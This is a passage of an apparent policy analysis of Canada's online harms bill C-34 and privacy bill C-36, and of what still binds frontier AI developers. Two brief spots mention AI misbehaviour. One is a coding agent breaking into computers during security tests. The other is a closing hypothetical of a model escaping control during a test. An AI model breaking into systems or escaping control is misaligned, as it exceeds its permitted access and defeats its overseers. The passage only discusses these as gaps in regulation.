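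But an act of terrorism under the bill needs a political, religious or ideological purpose, and an aim such as intimidating the public. Someone who wants to poison a city out of personal revenge has no such purpose. The same instructions might not count as inciting violence either, because that category covers content that actively encourages or threatens violence, and a recipe does neither. The crisis rule would apply if the user announced a plan to kill people, but a careful user would hide the plan by pretending to be a student.

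The bill covers cyberattacks less well, because its chatbot duties mostly concern what a chatbot tells its user. A coding agent that breaks into a hospital's computers may never communicate harmful content, and a break-in is not one of the four harmful behaviours. Regulations could add unauthorised access to the list, and this would probably be lawful because one of the bill's purposes is to reduce harm to "other persons" as well as to users. Such a rule would not have covered the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests, because the public was not using the models in those tests.

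The bill would also not cover much of the election example, in which a consultancy sends voters invented quotations from a candidate. Its seven kinds of harmful content don't include ordinary political lies. Large social media companies would have to label some synthetic audio and images, but not made-up quotations in plain text.

### Regulations again

C-34 leaves much to later rules. Cabinet would set the user threshold, decide how to count users, designate smaller services and choose when the Act comes into force. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission of Canada, would make rules on the measures chatbot operators must take against harmful content and behaviour, and in a crisis.

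During the House debate in October 2026, one MP defended this by claiming that a bill that settled every issue would be 1,500 pages long, according to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026). Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, found the claim implausible and said the open issues numbered in the dozens. He has a point about coverage, at least, since the EU's Digital Services Act states in its text that its strictest rules begin at 45 million monthly users, and C-34 could have included a number just as easily.

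Even so, MPs know more about this bill than they did about AIDA in 2022. It specifies which content and behaviour an operator must guard against, and its crisis rule could work without further regulations. The separate Commission also partly addresses Barry Sookman's complaint that one department would both write and enforce AIDA's rules. The Commission would still write and enforce the rules for many duties, but it would be outside the minister's department. Cabinet would still decide which chatbots the duties apply to. Before regulating a new category of other online services, Cabinet would need a recommendation from the Commission based on an analysis of the risk to children, but the bill has no such requirement for chatbots.

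The bill's rules could also take effect before the regulator is ready. Conservative MP Jacob Mantle told the House that, by the government's own estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to prepare. Geist objected that the ban on social media accounts for under-16s could start before anyone could grant the exemptions the bill promises. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary advised the committee to delay the ban until the Commission can review companies' safety plans. The ban does not apply to chatbots, but their operators could have to take "adequate" measures before the Commission had issued any guidance, if cabinet brought that duty into force first.

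Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who asked Parliament in 2023 to regulate dangerous capabilities, called C-34 an important first step. He thought its effect would depend on how the government worked out the details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

By 5 December 2026 the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year. The Liberals now have a majority, so the opposition cannot force changes as it could have with AIDA. MediaPolicy.ca predicts the Liberals will vote down many of the Conservatives' amendments.

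### Bill C-36 and decisions about people

Solomon introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. It would replace Canada's privacy law for businesses and do a small part of what AIDA was meant to do. According to HR Reporter's *The most significant change to Canada's private sector privacy legislation*, the bill defines an automated decision system as "any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", using anything from fixed rules to a neural network.

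This definition is broader than the one in the amended AIDA. It expressly includes rules-based systems, such as the driving-licence filter that arguably fell outside AIDA. The word "assists" also extends it to tools that leave the final choice to a person, so companies could not avoid the law just by having someone approve each result.

The duties also depend on whether the system's prediction, recommendation or decision could have a "legal or similarly significant effect" on someone. The previous privacy bill, part of C-27, used "significant impact". Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* describes the new wording as narrower and closer to the EU's data protection law. A refused mortgage clearly meets the test and a film recommendation almost certainly does not, but a personalised price that costs a customer $40 more is harder to classify. C-36 has no list of uses to settle such cases, so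 it keeps the vagueness of an impact test.

A mistake matters less here because the duty is light. A bank that uses software to refuse a loan must explain, if the applicant asks, what kind of personal information the software used, where it came from and which factors mattered most (Gowling WLG summarises the section). Businesses must also describe their use of these systems in their privacy policies. AIDA would have made the bank assess and test the software and reduce its risks before using it. An explanation helps an applicant challenge the decision in their own case, but it will seldom reveal that the software treats women worse on average.

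These rules probably wouldn't cover many employers. Federal privacy law has covered job applicants mainly at federally regulated businesses, such as banks and airlines, because the provinces regulate most employment. Under C-36, a restaurant might not owe applicants an explanation even if it screened résumés with the same software as a bank.

C-36 would apply to a frontier developer that handles personal information, just as it would to a shop that does. Its duties would not depend on how dangerous a model is, so a developer whose model could design a pathogen would have no extra duties for that reason.

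The two bills also depend on the same regulator. C-36 would rename C-34's Commission and give it responsibility for privacy (Fasken, 2026), so a delay to C-34 could also delay C-36. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026, C-36 was waiting for Parliament's fall session. Even if Parliament passes it, C-36 probably won't take effect until about 2030, according to *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (Parliament Audit, 2026).

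### What binds a frontier developer now

The government now plans to rely on its June 2026 strategy, *AI for All*, instead of a general AI law. *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026) describes the privacy bill as part of carrying out that strategy. The strategy and the government's consultation on AI transparency could both lead to legislation, but neither creates a duty that a regulator could enforce against a developer.

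Canada also has a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, published in September 2023, with no penalty for companies that don't sign. Those that do sign agree, among other things, to assess foreseeable misuse, test their systems and publish information about what the systems can and cannot do. These commitments are close to what AIDA would have required of general-purpose systems. The government meant the code to fill the gap until AIDA took effect, and it remains in place more than three years later.

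The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in November 2024 with $50 million over five years, supports research on the risks of advanced AI. Officials could learn much more from its work about what models can do. But no Canadian statute requires developers to give the institute models to test, so it depends on companies' cooperation.

Existing law does bind developers, and there is a reasonable case for relying on it. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misled about bereavement fares. The tribunal applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation and did not have to decide whether the chatbot was "high-impact". Privacy, competition, human rights and criminal law also apply to companies that use AI. Parliament can fill specific gaps, as it is trying to do with chatbots, without defining AI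 for every purpose.

The argument is much weaker for frontier risks. The Air Canada passenger had a receipt and a loss of about $650. If a model has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people, nobody can sue until the attack happens, and by then no developer could pay for the damage. The law against criminal negligence might deter some recklessness, but it does not require a company to test its model or tell the government the results.

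Suppose a laboratory in Toronto trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it only to help design the next one. Canadian law would not require the laboratory to register the model, assess its catastrophic risks or report that the model escaped control during a test, unless the escape triggered a duty under some other law, such as the duty to report a privacy breach. Passing C-34 and C-36 as they stand would not change this. If the laboratory were also a large frontier developer under California's SB 53, it would have to send summaries of its internal risk assessments to that state's Office of Emergency Services, but the Canadian government would have no right to see them.
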